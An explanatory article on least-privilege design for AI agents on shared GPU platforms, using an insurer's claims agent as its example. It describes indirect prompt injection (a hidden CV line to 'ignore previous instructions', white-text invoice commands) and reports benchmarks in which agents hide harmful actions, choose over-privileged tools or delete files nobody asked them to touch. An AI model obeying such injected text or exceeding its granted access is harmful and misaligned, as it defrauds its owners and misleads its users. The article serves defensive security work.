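# Least-privilege design for autonomous AI agents on shared GPU platforms

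## The shared platform, its agents and the two kinds of access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or approving a payment, and carries them out through tools. The model usually runs on expensive graphics processors (GPUs), which many organisations now pool. The usual reason, given by Red Hat, which sells software for such platforms, is that a GPU serving only one workload often sits underused, so companies put several tenants on each machine. A tenant is a team or customer whose workloads the platform must keep apart from everyone else's. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* notes that sharing a cluster of machines also simplifies administration but creates new problems with security, fairness and "noisy neighbours" that use up what others need.

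Least-privilege design means giving each agent only the access its job requires. On a shared platform, an agent has two kinds of access. It can act in other systems, such as a payment system, with whatever authority its owner gave it. It also runs on a physical machine next to strangers' programs, and a separate set of controls governs what it can reach there.

### A claims agent

For example, an insurer's agent reads claim files and queries a policy database. It can approve payments up to 500 dollars and escalates larger ones to a human claims handler.

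Allianz runs a system similar to the example agent. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. One of its seven agents plans the work, one looks after data security, four check the cover, the weather, the signs of fraud and the amount, and an audit agent summarises the results. The agents finish in under five minutes, and a person then makes every payment decision. The example agent goes further and pays small claims itself. Allianz already uses full automation in German pet insurance, where it accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The German system looks more like a fixed pipeline than an agent, because software extracts the fields of an invoice and models check them against policy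 data.

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer has written down the steps, so a security engineer can read the code and list every table and payment call the program will ever need to access. Nobody can write that list for the claims agent because it is an autonomous decision-making workload, in which the model picks each step at run time after reading the result of the last one. For a flooded kitchen, it may look up the policy, then the claimant's earlier claims, then ask for a plumber's invoice. It may take different steps for a stolen bicycle, or for the same kitchen on another day.

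### Prompt injection

Since the next step depends on text the model has just read, whoever wrote that text has some influence over the step. Prompt injection exploits this influence. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. A claimant could hide instructions in an invoice the same way, using white text on a white background. Security people call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the system and only writes text that it later reads.

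A similar problem occurs in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models. A model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to favour its owner's instructions or by marking untrusted passages. Neither method creates a boundary between instructions and data, and he thinks it quite possible that no method ever will.

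Measured success rates for indirect prompt injection vary a lot with the set-up. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and a successful attack makes it mark an email about a critical deadline as read and return a harmless-looking summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

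Unlike a real fraudster, contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones they tested. A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), still found that attacks succeeded when no defences were in place. A model acting as judge classified 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, and a simpler rule-based check classified 15.4%. Those averages mix models as old as Claude 3 Haiku with ones as recent as GPT-5.4, so they are a poor guide to any single current model. *INFUSE* also measured damage to the agents' ordinary work, which matters because a hostile invoice that only confuses a claims agent is still a problem. GPT-4o-mini's task score fell from 77.5% to 62.6% once the material contained injected text.

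Even the lowest of these rates is worrying for the insurer, because a fraudster can file again. At 0.5% per try, 200 independent tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide to the scale, because real tries take effort and aren't independent, and someone should notice 200 strange invoices.

Recorded incidents are rarer than the preceding discussion might suggest. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database.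 That may well be right, but we would expect the same explanation if practitioners overrated the risk. The design advice is the same either way. OWASP and David C both tell developers to assume that some hostile text will get through, and to limit what the system can do when it does.

### One claim's path through the platform

Suppose a customer claims 310 dollars for a ruined carpet. The agent's own code, which picks up the claim file, runs in a container. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. A container packages a program with the files it needs and lets it run as if it had the operating system to itself, but all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices.

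Kubernetes is a widely used system that places containers on machines and replaces containers that fail. Its smallest unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address and storage. Most pods hold just one container, according to Kubernetes' *Pods*.

A virtual machine isolates software more strongly than a container does. It imitates a whole computer and has its own operating-system kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical server and keeps them apart. Platforms often run containers inside virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends assigning each virtual machine to a single tenant, who may run many containers inside it. Several tenants' virtual machines may share a server. NVIDIA warns that the separation between containers in one virtual machine may be weaker than the separation between virtual machines.

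Back to the carpet. The agent's code assembles a prompt from the insurer's instructions, the claim and a list of available tools, and sends it to the inference server, a program that keeps the model loaded and answers requests, often from many agents at once. The inference server hands the calculation to the GPU through the GPU driver, the software that controls the device on behalf of programs. The work itself takes the form of GPU kernels, small programs that the GPU runs in thousands of parallel threads. (They share only a name with the operating-system kernel.)

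A GPU uses direct memory access to read and write the machine's main memory without the central processor copying each piece of data. A device with unrestricted access could read any program's data. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the hardware that prevents this by checking which addresses each device may access. When an operator assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the hypervisor uses the IOMMU to confine the GPU to that virtual machine's memory, as Red Hat explains. Containers that share an operating-system kernel don't get this isolation. They also share the GPU driver, so upgrading it affects every tenant on the machine.

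This time the model's text reply is a request to use the policy lookup tool. The agent's code passes the request to a tool server, a program that offers the agent a set of functions and carries them out in outside systems. The tool server queries the policy database. The agent's code adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. After a few rounds, the reply is a request to approve 310 dollars, which the tool server sends to the payment system. If the carpet had cost 900 dollars, the correct reply would have been to escalate.

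The same claim has by now left traces in several places, next to other things worth stealing.

| Layer | What it holds | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | The claim file, the prompt, any credentials the agent carries | Other containers, through the operating-system kernel |
| Tool server | Credentials for the policy database and the payment system | The insurer's other agents |
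| Inference server | Prompts and replies of every agent it serves, the model's weights | Any tenant that uses the same model |
| GPU driver | Control over which program uses which GPU memory | Every container on the same operating-system kernel |
| GPU | Weights, and the prompt in numerical form | Depends on how the operator divides the GPU |

### Authentication and authorisation

A principal is any person, program or machine that can hold access. It proves its identity with a credential, which is a secret or a signed token. A system that receives a request must establish which principal sent it (authentication) and decide whether that principal may have what it asks for (authorisation).

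In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, Bob has permission only to read pods in projectCaribou, a namespace (a named partition of the cluster). His requests to read pods there succeed. If he tries to change something in projectCaribou, or to read in a different namespace, Kubernetes denies the request even though it has confirmed his identity.

In Kubernetes, a service account is an identity for a workload instead of a person. Every pod has one, and if the owner assigns none, the pod receives its namespace's default account. By default, Kubernetes also places the account's token inside the pod, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains, although the owner can switch this off. The default account can do very little. Accounts that owners create for their workloads can do more, and some outside services, such as a cloud provider's, can be set to accept them too. The tokens are bearer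 tokens, which means that the receiving system accepts them from whoever presents them, so a thief who copies the claims agent's token can do whatever the agent's account is permitted to do.

Prompt injection works without stolen credentials. Suppose a hidden line in an invoice causes the agent to approve 480 dollars for a carpet that never existed. Authentication succeeds because the request comes from the claims agent, and authorisation succeeds because 480 dollars is under the limit. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He says a successful injection can do as much damage as an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, so the 500-dollar limit protects the insurer only if the payment system enforces it, and an instruction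 in the prompt is not enough.

### How the two kinds of access connect

Access to the machine covers the processors, GPU, memory, files and network that a workload may use on the platform. The operating-system kernel, the hypervisor, the driver and the IOMMU enforce it. Access to outside systems covers what the workload may do elsewhere with the credentials it holds or can call on, and the policy database and the payment system enforce it. The claims agent needs little of either. On the machine, it needs a container, some memory and a network path to two servers, but no GPU of its own, because the inference server has one. Outside, it needs to read policies and approve small payments.

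An insurer can control one kind of access well and the other very badly. It might give the agent its own virtual machine but a payment credential with no spending limit, or a carefully limited credential on a server where other tenants can read the agent's memory.

The second mistake shows how access to the machine can become access to outside systems. Anyone who reads another workload's memory can copy the credentials in it and use them from any location the outside system accepts. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security* warns that an attacker who takes over one host in a Kubernetes cluster can retrieve all the Secrets mounted on it (the objects that store passwords and keys) and then move on through the cluster. The agent's credentials are normally in the main memory of the agent container or the tool server, so a leak confined to GPU memory would expose claim texts, but it would expose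 a password only if someone had put it in a prompt.

Whoever holds an administrator's credential can start new pods, replace the agent's software with another version, or attach a debugger to a running program. In an ordinary system they can also read everything, because data in use lies unencrypted in memory where administrators can get at it, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out. Trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operator, exist for this reason. A developer tired of restarting the tool server by hand might give the claims agent a service account with administrator's rights over the cluster. A line of white text in an invoice could then lead the agent to start a new pod with access to the host's files and to every other tenant's secrets on that host, without any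 failure of hardware isolation.

### Who distrusts whom

NVIDIA describes a three-way standoff between the model's owner, the infrastructure operator and the tenant who supplies the data. Agents on the platform add a few more people to consider.

- The agent's owner, here the insurer, fears that neighbours or the operator's staff will read claim files and credentials, that the model's provider will misuse or leak the data, and that someone will turn the agent's own authority against the company.
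- The user, say a claims handler who sets the agent to work, fears that it will do things in the handler's name that the handler never wanted. The competition results bear on this directly, since a user who sees only the final answer may never find out.
- Other tenants fear the insurer's workload much as the insurer fears theirs: it may read their memory or slow them down.
- The platform operator cannot assume that a tenant's code is harmless. It may try to gain extra privileges or break out onto the host.
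- The model owner fears theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, above all by the operator who controls the machine they run on.

NVIDIA's scheme has no place for the claimant, who has no account on the platform and no credential but can still put text in front of the model. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An agent that sorts email can easily follow this rule, but the claims agent could not do its job if the rule were applied strictly, because it must read the claimant's text to decide whether to pay, and no claimant may approve a claim.

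## What least privilege requires when the steps are not known in advance

The insurer has to give its agent some authority that no claimant holds, so it needs a rule for how much to give. The usual rule, least privilege, dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage that a bug, a careless user or an attacker can cause.

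The difficulty is deciding what counts as "the job". In a fixed pipeline the code defines it, but the claims agent's job could be handling claims, handling this carpet claim, or making its next policy lookup. Each narrower definition requires fewer privileges than the one before but is harder to administer.

### What the principle does not cover

Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone. The insurer applies it when a human handler must approve a 900-dollar claim that the agent prepared. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a similar principle, that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, as separate from least privilege. An agent can satisfy separation of duties and still break least privilege, for example if a handler approves every payment but the agent can read every customer's medical file.

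A sandbox restricts the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach, but it does not control which requests a payment system accepts. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that runs coding agents under operating-system restrictions, distinguishes sandboxing from least privilege when it maps those restrictions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It lists network limits under boundary protection, and file limits under access control, information flow and process isolation. It lists only the removal of administrator rights under least privilege.

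Zero trust means that a system trusts no user or program by default, even inside the company's own network. A zero-trust payment system could check every request an agent makes and still approve them all if someone had given the agent far more access than it needed.

### Why organisations settled for roles

A role is a bundle of permissions that goes with a job, such as claims handler. Fitting an employee's access to each task would take a request and an approval several times a day, so companies grant the bundle once and leave it in place. Noyan (2026) writes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that access control stopped at roles because going further would have taken too much time and coordination.

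Permission bundles have to cover everything the job might involve, so they end up very large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

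Noyan argues that slow approval no longer justifies giving agents broad permissions, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it in milliseconds, with no request queue. Noyan is right about the speed, but the text often doesn't contain enough information to decide which permissions the task needs.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. In its opening example, four coding agents receive a casual request to tidy a directory of five files, two of which are rubbish. Three of them also delete a backup file of credentials.

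Exact values are often missing too. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which derives permissions from the task, down to a transfer's amount and destination account. A request like "Pay the plumber's invoice" contains neither, so the user must refine it or answer a question while the agent is working. For this reason, PAuth's benchmark of 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls includes vague and refined versions of tasks.

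Even a clear task may have no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, several grants were each as small as possible but allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Someone at the company still has to choose between these grants, because ranking them by severity often doesn't identify one as best. Microsoft's own scale puts a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) on the same level as one that reaches 11.

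The claims agent's problem is different because its task text hardly varies. "Process claim 4417" calls for the same tools as "Process claim 4418", so a program that derived a list of tools from the task text would return the same list every day, and that fixed list is a role. The claims differ in the policyholder, the account to be paid and the amount. For an agent this specialised, per-task permissions are useful mainly because they can restrict those values.

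### Five levels of control over one claim

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should decide whether to authorise each tool call, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. It distinguishes five levels at which an owner can set limits: which tools the model sees, whether a particular call may go ahead, what values (arguments) the call may contain, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of its work.

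Here is how the insurer might set each of them for the 310-dollar carpet.

| Level | Limit for this claim | What could still go wrong if this were the only limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Policy lookup, document request, payment approval and escalation, but no tool that edits the database directly | The agent pays the claim ten times |
| Call | One payment approval, and only after a successful policy lookup | The one payment goes to the wrong account |
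| Arguments | This customer's policy number, the bank account on the policy, at most 310 dollars | The agent reads more of the customer's record than it needs |
| Data returned | The cover, the excess and the payment account | The agent passes its payment authority to another agent |
| Sub-agents | An invoice-reading sub-agent may open one document and cannot pay anyone | The main agent misuses its own tools |

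Limits on arguments, such as the 500-dollar cap, provide most of the insurer's protection. Lowering the cap to the 310 dollars on the claim form reduces the possible loss a little, but the claimant wrote that figure. Allowing payment only to the bank account in the policy record helps more, because no text in an invoice can change that account.

An agent can end up with too much access even if the decision at every call was correct. *CreepScope* (2026) separates authority that the task never needed from authority that it needed earlier but no longer needs. For example, once the agent has looked up the carpet owner's policy, it no longer needs access to the policy database, and the insurer could withdraw that access before the agent opens the invoice.

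### Noyan's test of task-based permissions

An agent may receive a permission that its task does not need (an over-grant) or lack one that it does (an under-grant). Over-grants are useful to an attacker and usually go unnoticed, while under-grants stop the work.

Noyan, an independent researcher, measured both on an invented company with six departments. A language model generated 600 task prompts. Each is labelled with the smallest set of permissions the task requires, chosen from 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert relabelled tasks and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Noyan used 500 prompts for training and kept 100 for testing.

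In this design, the agent receives a permission only if the permission passes three checks. First, it must be on a fixed list, the department's role ceiling. Second, a classifier, the small language model RoBERTa-large, estimates from the task description how likely the task is to need each permission, and that estimate must meet a threshold. Third, a set of rules removes dangerous combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests in the same task. Noyan recommends higher thresholds for riskier permissions, with 0.8 for the most dangerous, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest.

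The scoring also weights permissions by risk. Four permissions count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all fifteen has 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points of exposure. If a task needs one 3-point permission and one 2-point permission, a perfect grant would keep those 5 points and remove the other 26, or about 84% of the total.

| Limits in force | Average points removed, out of 31 | Share of exposure removed | Tasks with an under-grant |
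|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the combination rules | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the classifier. The role ceiling adds 0.2 percentage points, all from two test tasks where it removed a permission the task required. The score rises even when a required permission is removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The permissions an agent keeps are more informative. With the classifier alone, the agent held an average of 4.89 points, of which 0.53 were over-grants. With the role ceiling alone, it held 22.35.

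The recommended setting under-grants too often to meet the standard for real use that Noyan set before running the experiments. That standard required under-grants on fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over permission types) of at least 0.90. The setting reached a precision of 0.915 but under-granted on 21% of tasks, and no other setting met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true under-grant rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, which is still above the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that saw six worked examples and had no special training, under-granted on only 11% of tasks but over-granted on 42%. RoBERTa-large over-granted on 23% in the same comparison.

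At a rate of 21%, about one in five of the insurer's tasks would stop and wait for a person to approve more access. People aren't careful with such requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many under-grants would probably become over-grants when people approved the requests.

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% also depends on how broad the roles were. The departments' ceilings ranged from 16 to 26 points out of 31, which suits a general assistant that anyone in the department can ask to do anything. An agent that only handles small claims would start with a much narrower role and gain less from a classifier. Noyan trained and tested on the same departments, so the results don't show whether the classifier would work for a new one.

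Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the weighted over-grants that remained. Noyan concludes that this permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and that splitting it would help more than a better classifier. For the insurer, "read the policy database" should become "read these three fields of this customer's policy".

### Elastic least privilege

Noyan's classifier sets the permissions before the agent starts. Suppose the agent then learns that a leak in the flat upstairs wet the carpet, and it needs to check whether the neighbour, whom the task description never mentioned, has the same insurer. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent's access can expand during a task and then shrink back.

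The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can request more within limits its owner has set in advance. Each extra permission expires, and it draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The budget refills slowly, and when it runs out the agent drops back to the baseline. Some operations and combinations are forbidden regardless of the budget. A separate program, the issuer, grants and withdraws permissions and deducts from the budget, so the limits hold even when hostile text has taken control of the model. The model receives the rate at which each permission uses the budget and can return a permission early to conserve it.

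The price per minute depends on three quantities:

cost rate = s × Σ (h × w), summed over the extra permissions the agent holds.

The weight w measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, so requests made in a burst soon count much more heavily.

The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main combination, from Meta's "Rule of Two", is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. If the agent already has a fraction φ of these three parts, s = 1/(1 − φ), which gives 1.5 for one part and 3 for two. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the set. A part still counts after the agent returns the permission, because an agent that has read private data still has the text in its context.

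Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated coding assistant that has a budget of 600 units and regains 5 per minute. To repair a program in a public repository (a project's store of code), it first spends 1.5 units per minute on permission to read the code. It requests write access once it has found the fault and gives up both permissions six minutes later. This uses 93 units in total, while taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. Later, the assistant receives a hostile message with instructions to collect its owner's private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, and the ceiling blocks the attempt to publish. The simulation shows how the rules interact, but its parameters are illustrative and it did not use a real model.

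The scheme has a provable bound. Over any period, the weight of the extra permissions multiplied by the minutes the agent holds them cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any top-up from the owner. With the simulation's numbers, the limit for an hour without top-ups is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, though delays in withdrawing access can push the real figure slightly higher. The bound also assumes that every route to an outside system passes through the issuer, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption. A tool server with its own stored password would violate that assumption.

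The insurer's agent reads the claimant's text, looks at customer data and approves payments. It therefore has all three parts of the forbidden combination on every claim, and the ceiling would block every payment. Parkinson and colleagues accept that some legitimate work needs either an exception that the owner approves for each use or a trusted step that cleans the data and hands it to a separate session. The insurer might let one agent read the invoice and pass a few checked fields to a second agent that makes the payment.

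The budget also counts the minutes an agent holds a permission but not how often the agent uses it. An agent with payment authority for one minute could approve dozens of payments. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure, which can happen in seconds, and advise putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. The limits on calls and arguments would have to stay in place.

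### Do agents choose the stronger tool?

One argument for visible prices is that agents choose badly without them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The original experiment tested something narrower than whether agents habitually pick the most powerful tool on the list.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each scenario gives an agent six simulated tools, any one of which can complete the task. Three have ordinary privileges and three have more than the task needs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course, which it can do through the adviser's system or by forcing the entry with an administrator's tool. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.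 The powerful tools work at once. The agent fails the test if it uses a powerful tool within five turns while an ordinary one remains untried.

On this test, the rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

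In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models and also ran a version without the errors on three of them. Removing the errors cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool from 56.6% to 8.1%, and from 63.4% to 6.1% for a larger Qwen model. For these two models, the headline rate mostly measures how they react to errors. The rates also seem sensitive to the set-up, as Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original test and 12.9% in the repeat.

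Several of these models are small or no longer current. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that tests on another benchmark, FORTIS, showed substantial over-privilege in ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests, though 27.0% would still be far too high for a tool that moves money.

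The repeat experiment was also the first test of the elastic proposal's central idea. Three of the experiment's four authors had written that proposal. Each tool description now ended with a note of the tool's privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, chose a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. Much of this improvement was only delay, because the model still used the powerful tool after trying each ordinary tool once and getting three errors. A second attempt at any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The notes raised the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool only from 18.8% to 21.5%. An instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools raised that share to 39.5% without the notes and 51.1% with them.

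Notes about the tools' response times produced no such improvement, so the models were reacting to the information about privilege. When the experimenters replaced 30% of the privilege scores with random numbers, two Qwen models still behaved almost as well. This helps an insurer whose scores are slightly inaccurate, but it also means a model can follow a wrong score, so attackers must not be able to edit the scores. Nobody has yet tested the scores together with an enforced budget.

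Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks without help from notes or instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but an insurer might find it acceptable. If the policy lookup is down, the agent should retry and then pass the claim to a handler. It should not look for another route into the database, and the surest way to prevent that is to leave the database-editing tool off its list.

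### Who controls the task description?

If a grant depends on the task description, anyone who can influence the description can influence the grant. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may request broader access than the task needs. Noyan concedes that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". It is unknown how often such an attack would succeed, because all 600 prompts in the data describe legitimate work.

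Noyan replies that the role ceiling and the combination rules still apply whatever the text contains. This is true, but by Noyan's own figures they would stop rather little. The ceiling alone leaves 72.1% of the exposure. The combination rules cut the ceilings of three departments by a further 11.5% to 13.6% and do not reduce the other three.

The rules also blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks in the data and analytics department. These tasks lost web access because everyone in the department may also read uploaded files, though none of the 28 needed to read one. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works and blocking it only when it tries to use both permissions. This should avoid nearly all of the false alarms, but it has not been tested.

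It would be safer for the insurer to keep the claimant's words out of the decision about permissions. Its claims system could write the task description from the claim number and the policy record, and fix the permissions before the agent opens the invoice. A hidden instruction could then make the agent misuse the permissions it has, but could not add any. Elastic least privilege gives up this protection for flexibility, because the agent can ask for more access during a task, after reading the claimant's documents. The issuer therefore has to treat every request as if the claimant might have written it.

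A narrower role makes a better fallback. In Noyan's security department, an attacker who fooled the classifier could reach permissions worth up to 23 of the 31 points, even with the combination rules in force. If the claims agent's role only lets it read policies and make one payment per claim, of up to 500 dollars, to the account on the policy, a claimant who controlled the whole task description could get no more than that. The insurer should therefore narrow the role first, and add a classifier only if the role still has to cover many kinds of task.

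## Whose authority an agent uses

A narrow role protects the insurer only if the payment system can identify when a request comes from the claims agent and who the agent is working for. It cannot do this if a claims handler has given the agent her own password, a practice that NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) describes as already common. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

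### What counts as one agent

People use the name "claims agent" for at least five things, which can change independently of each other.

| What the name may mean | In the example | What can identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights that choose each step | A version number |
| The configuration | The instructions, tools and limits the insurer approved | A version in the insurer's code repository |
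| The running instance | The pod now working on the carpet claim | A certificate for that pod |
| The machine | The server that the pod runs on | A document from the cloud provider, or a key in a security chip |
| The person it acts for | Maria, the handler who started it | A token from the insurer's login system |

For access control, an agent's identity is best defined as the name of an approved configuration, held by a running instance on a machine the insurer recognises. Maria's name should accompany that identity but not be part of it, because the same agent may work for a different handler in the afternoon.

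Knowing which program an agent runs is not enough to decide what it may access. In a Red Hat demonstration, operators can run the same summarising software as "summarizer-hr", which may read personnel documents, or as "summarizer-tech", which may read finance and engineering documents.

### How a program proves its name

A program could log in with a password, but someone would have to store the password where the program can find it, and a thief might find it there too. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, a verifiable name that a platform issues to a running program instead of a person. SPIRE, the software that SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes, implements the standard. It recognises a program by facts about where and how it runs. For the claims agent, the steps would be these:

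1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as spiffe://insurer.example/claims-agent, with the properties a program must have to receive it, for example a certain Kubernetes namespace, service account and container image.
2. A helper program on each machine (SPIRE calls it an agent too, though it has no language model) proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically sends the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
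3. The server sends the helper the entries that apply to its machine. The helper obtains signed certificates for them and keeps these ready.
4. The claims agent starts and requests its identity from the helper over a local connection, without presenting any secret. The helper finds out from the operating-system kernel which process is calling, and from Kubernetes which pod and service account the process belongs to.
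5. If these properties match the entry, the helper hands over the certificate.

The certificate uses X.509, the format that secure websites use. It holds a public key, an expiry time, the issuer's signature and one SPIFFE name. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* forbids a second name because it would complicate access decisions and audits. The certificate is also marked as unable to sign other certificates, so the claims agent cannot use it to name new programs.

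When the claims agent connects to the payment system, each side sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The payment system checks that the agent's certificate has not expired, that its signature leads back to an authority the system trusts, and that it belongs to a program rather than a signing authority. It rejects any certificate that holds more than one name. These checks authenticate the agent, but the certificate lists no permissions, so the payment system must still look up what the agent may do.

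An attacker who copies the certificate cannot use it without the private key. SPIFFE also has a token format, but it recommends certificates wherever possible because an attacker who intercepts a bearer token can reuse it.

The scheme depends on the machine's kernel to describe its processes correctly. An attacker who controls the kernel could probably obtain every certificate the helper holds, though hardware attestation can reduce this risk. Prompt injection doesn't require control of the kernel. If an agent follows a fraudster's instructions hidden in an invoice, it still receives its usual certificate, because the instructions change none of the properties the helper checks.

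### Copies, new models and sub-agents

If the insurer runs two copies of the agent, one for the carpet claim and one for a stolen bicycle, both match the same registration entry and receive the same name. That name is enough to decide whether either copy may pay, since their permissions should be equal, but an investigator can't use it to tell which copy paid a fraudster.

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their open-source platform, which gives every instance a separate certificate and ties the instance to one user and one task. By default, the platform stops an instance after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity, but keeps its files. The next message starts a new instance with a new identity and the old files. A claim that takes three days could pass through dozens of identities, so the log also needs the claim number to connect them.

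Replacing the model overnight causes the opposite problem, because the agent changes but its identity doesn't. The model runs on the inference server, so the agent's container stays the same. Cofide, a vendor of workload-identity software, gives examples of properties that SPIRE can check. They include the namespace, service account, container image and a hash of the program file, but not the model. The agent therefore still gets its usual certificate in the morning.

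The insurer decided to trust the agent with 500 dollars after testing the old model, and a new model may be more vulnerable to attack. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attack success rates differed between models by a factor of 17. The insurer should treat the model version as part of the configuration and approve a new model as carefully as it would approve a higher payment limit. An administrator could add the version to the pod as a label for SPIRE to check, though a label only records what someone typed and doesn't prove which weights are on the GPU.

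Whether a sub-agent has its own identity depends on how the claims agent starts it. An invoice reader in a separate pod can have its own registration entry, and the payment system can then refuse its requests. But often a "sub-agent" is only a second call to the model with different instructions, made by the same code in the same process. No outside service can distinguish that sub-agent from its parent, because both use the same keys. If the invoice reader must not be able to pay anyone, the insurer has to run it separately.

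### Acting as Maria or for Maria

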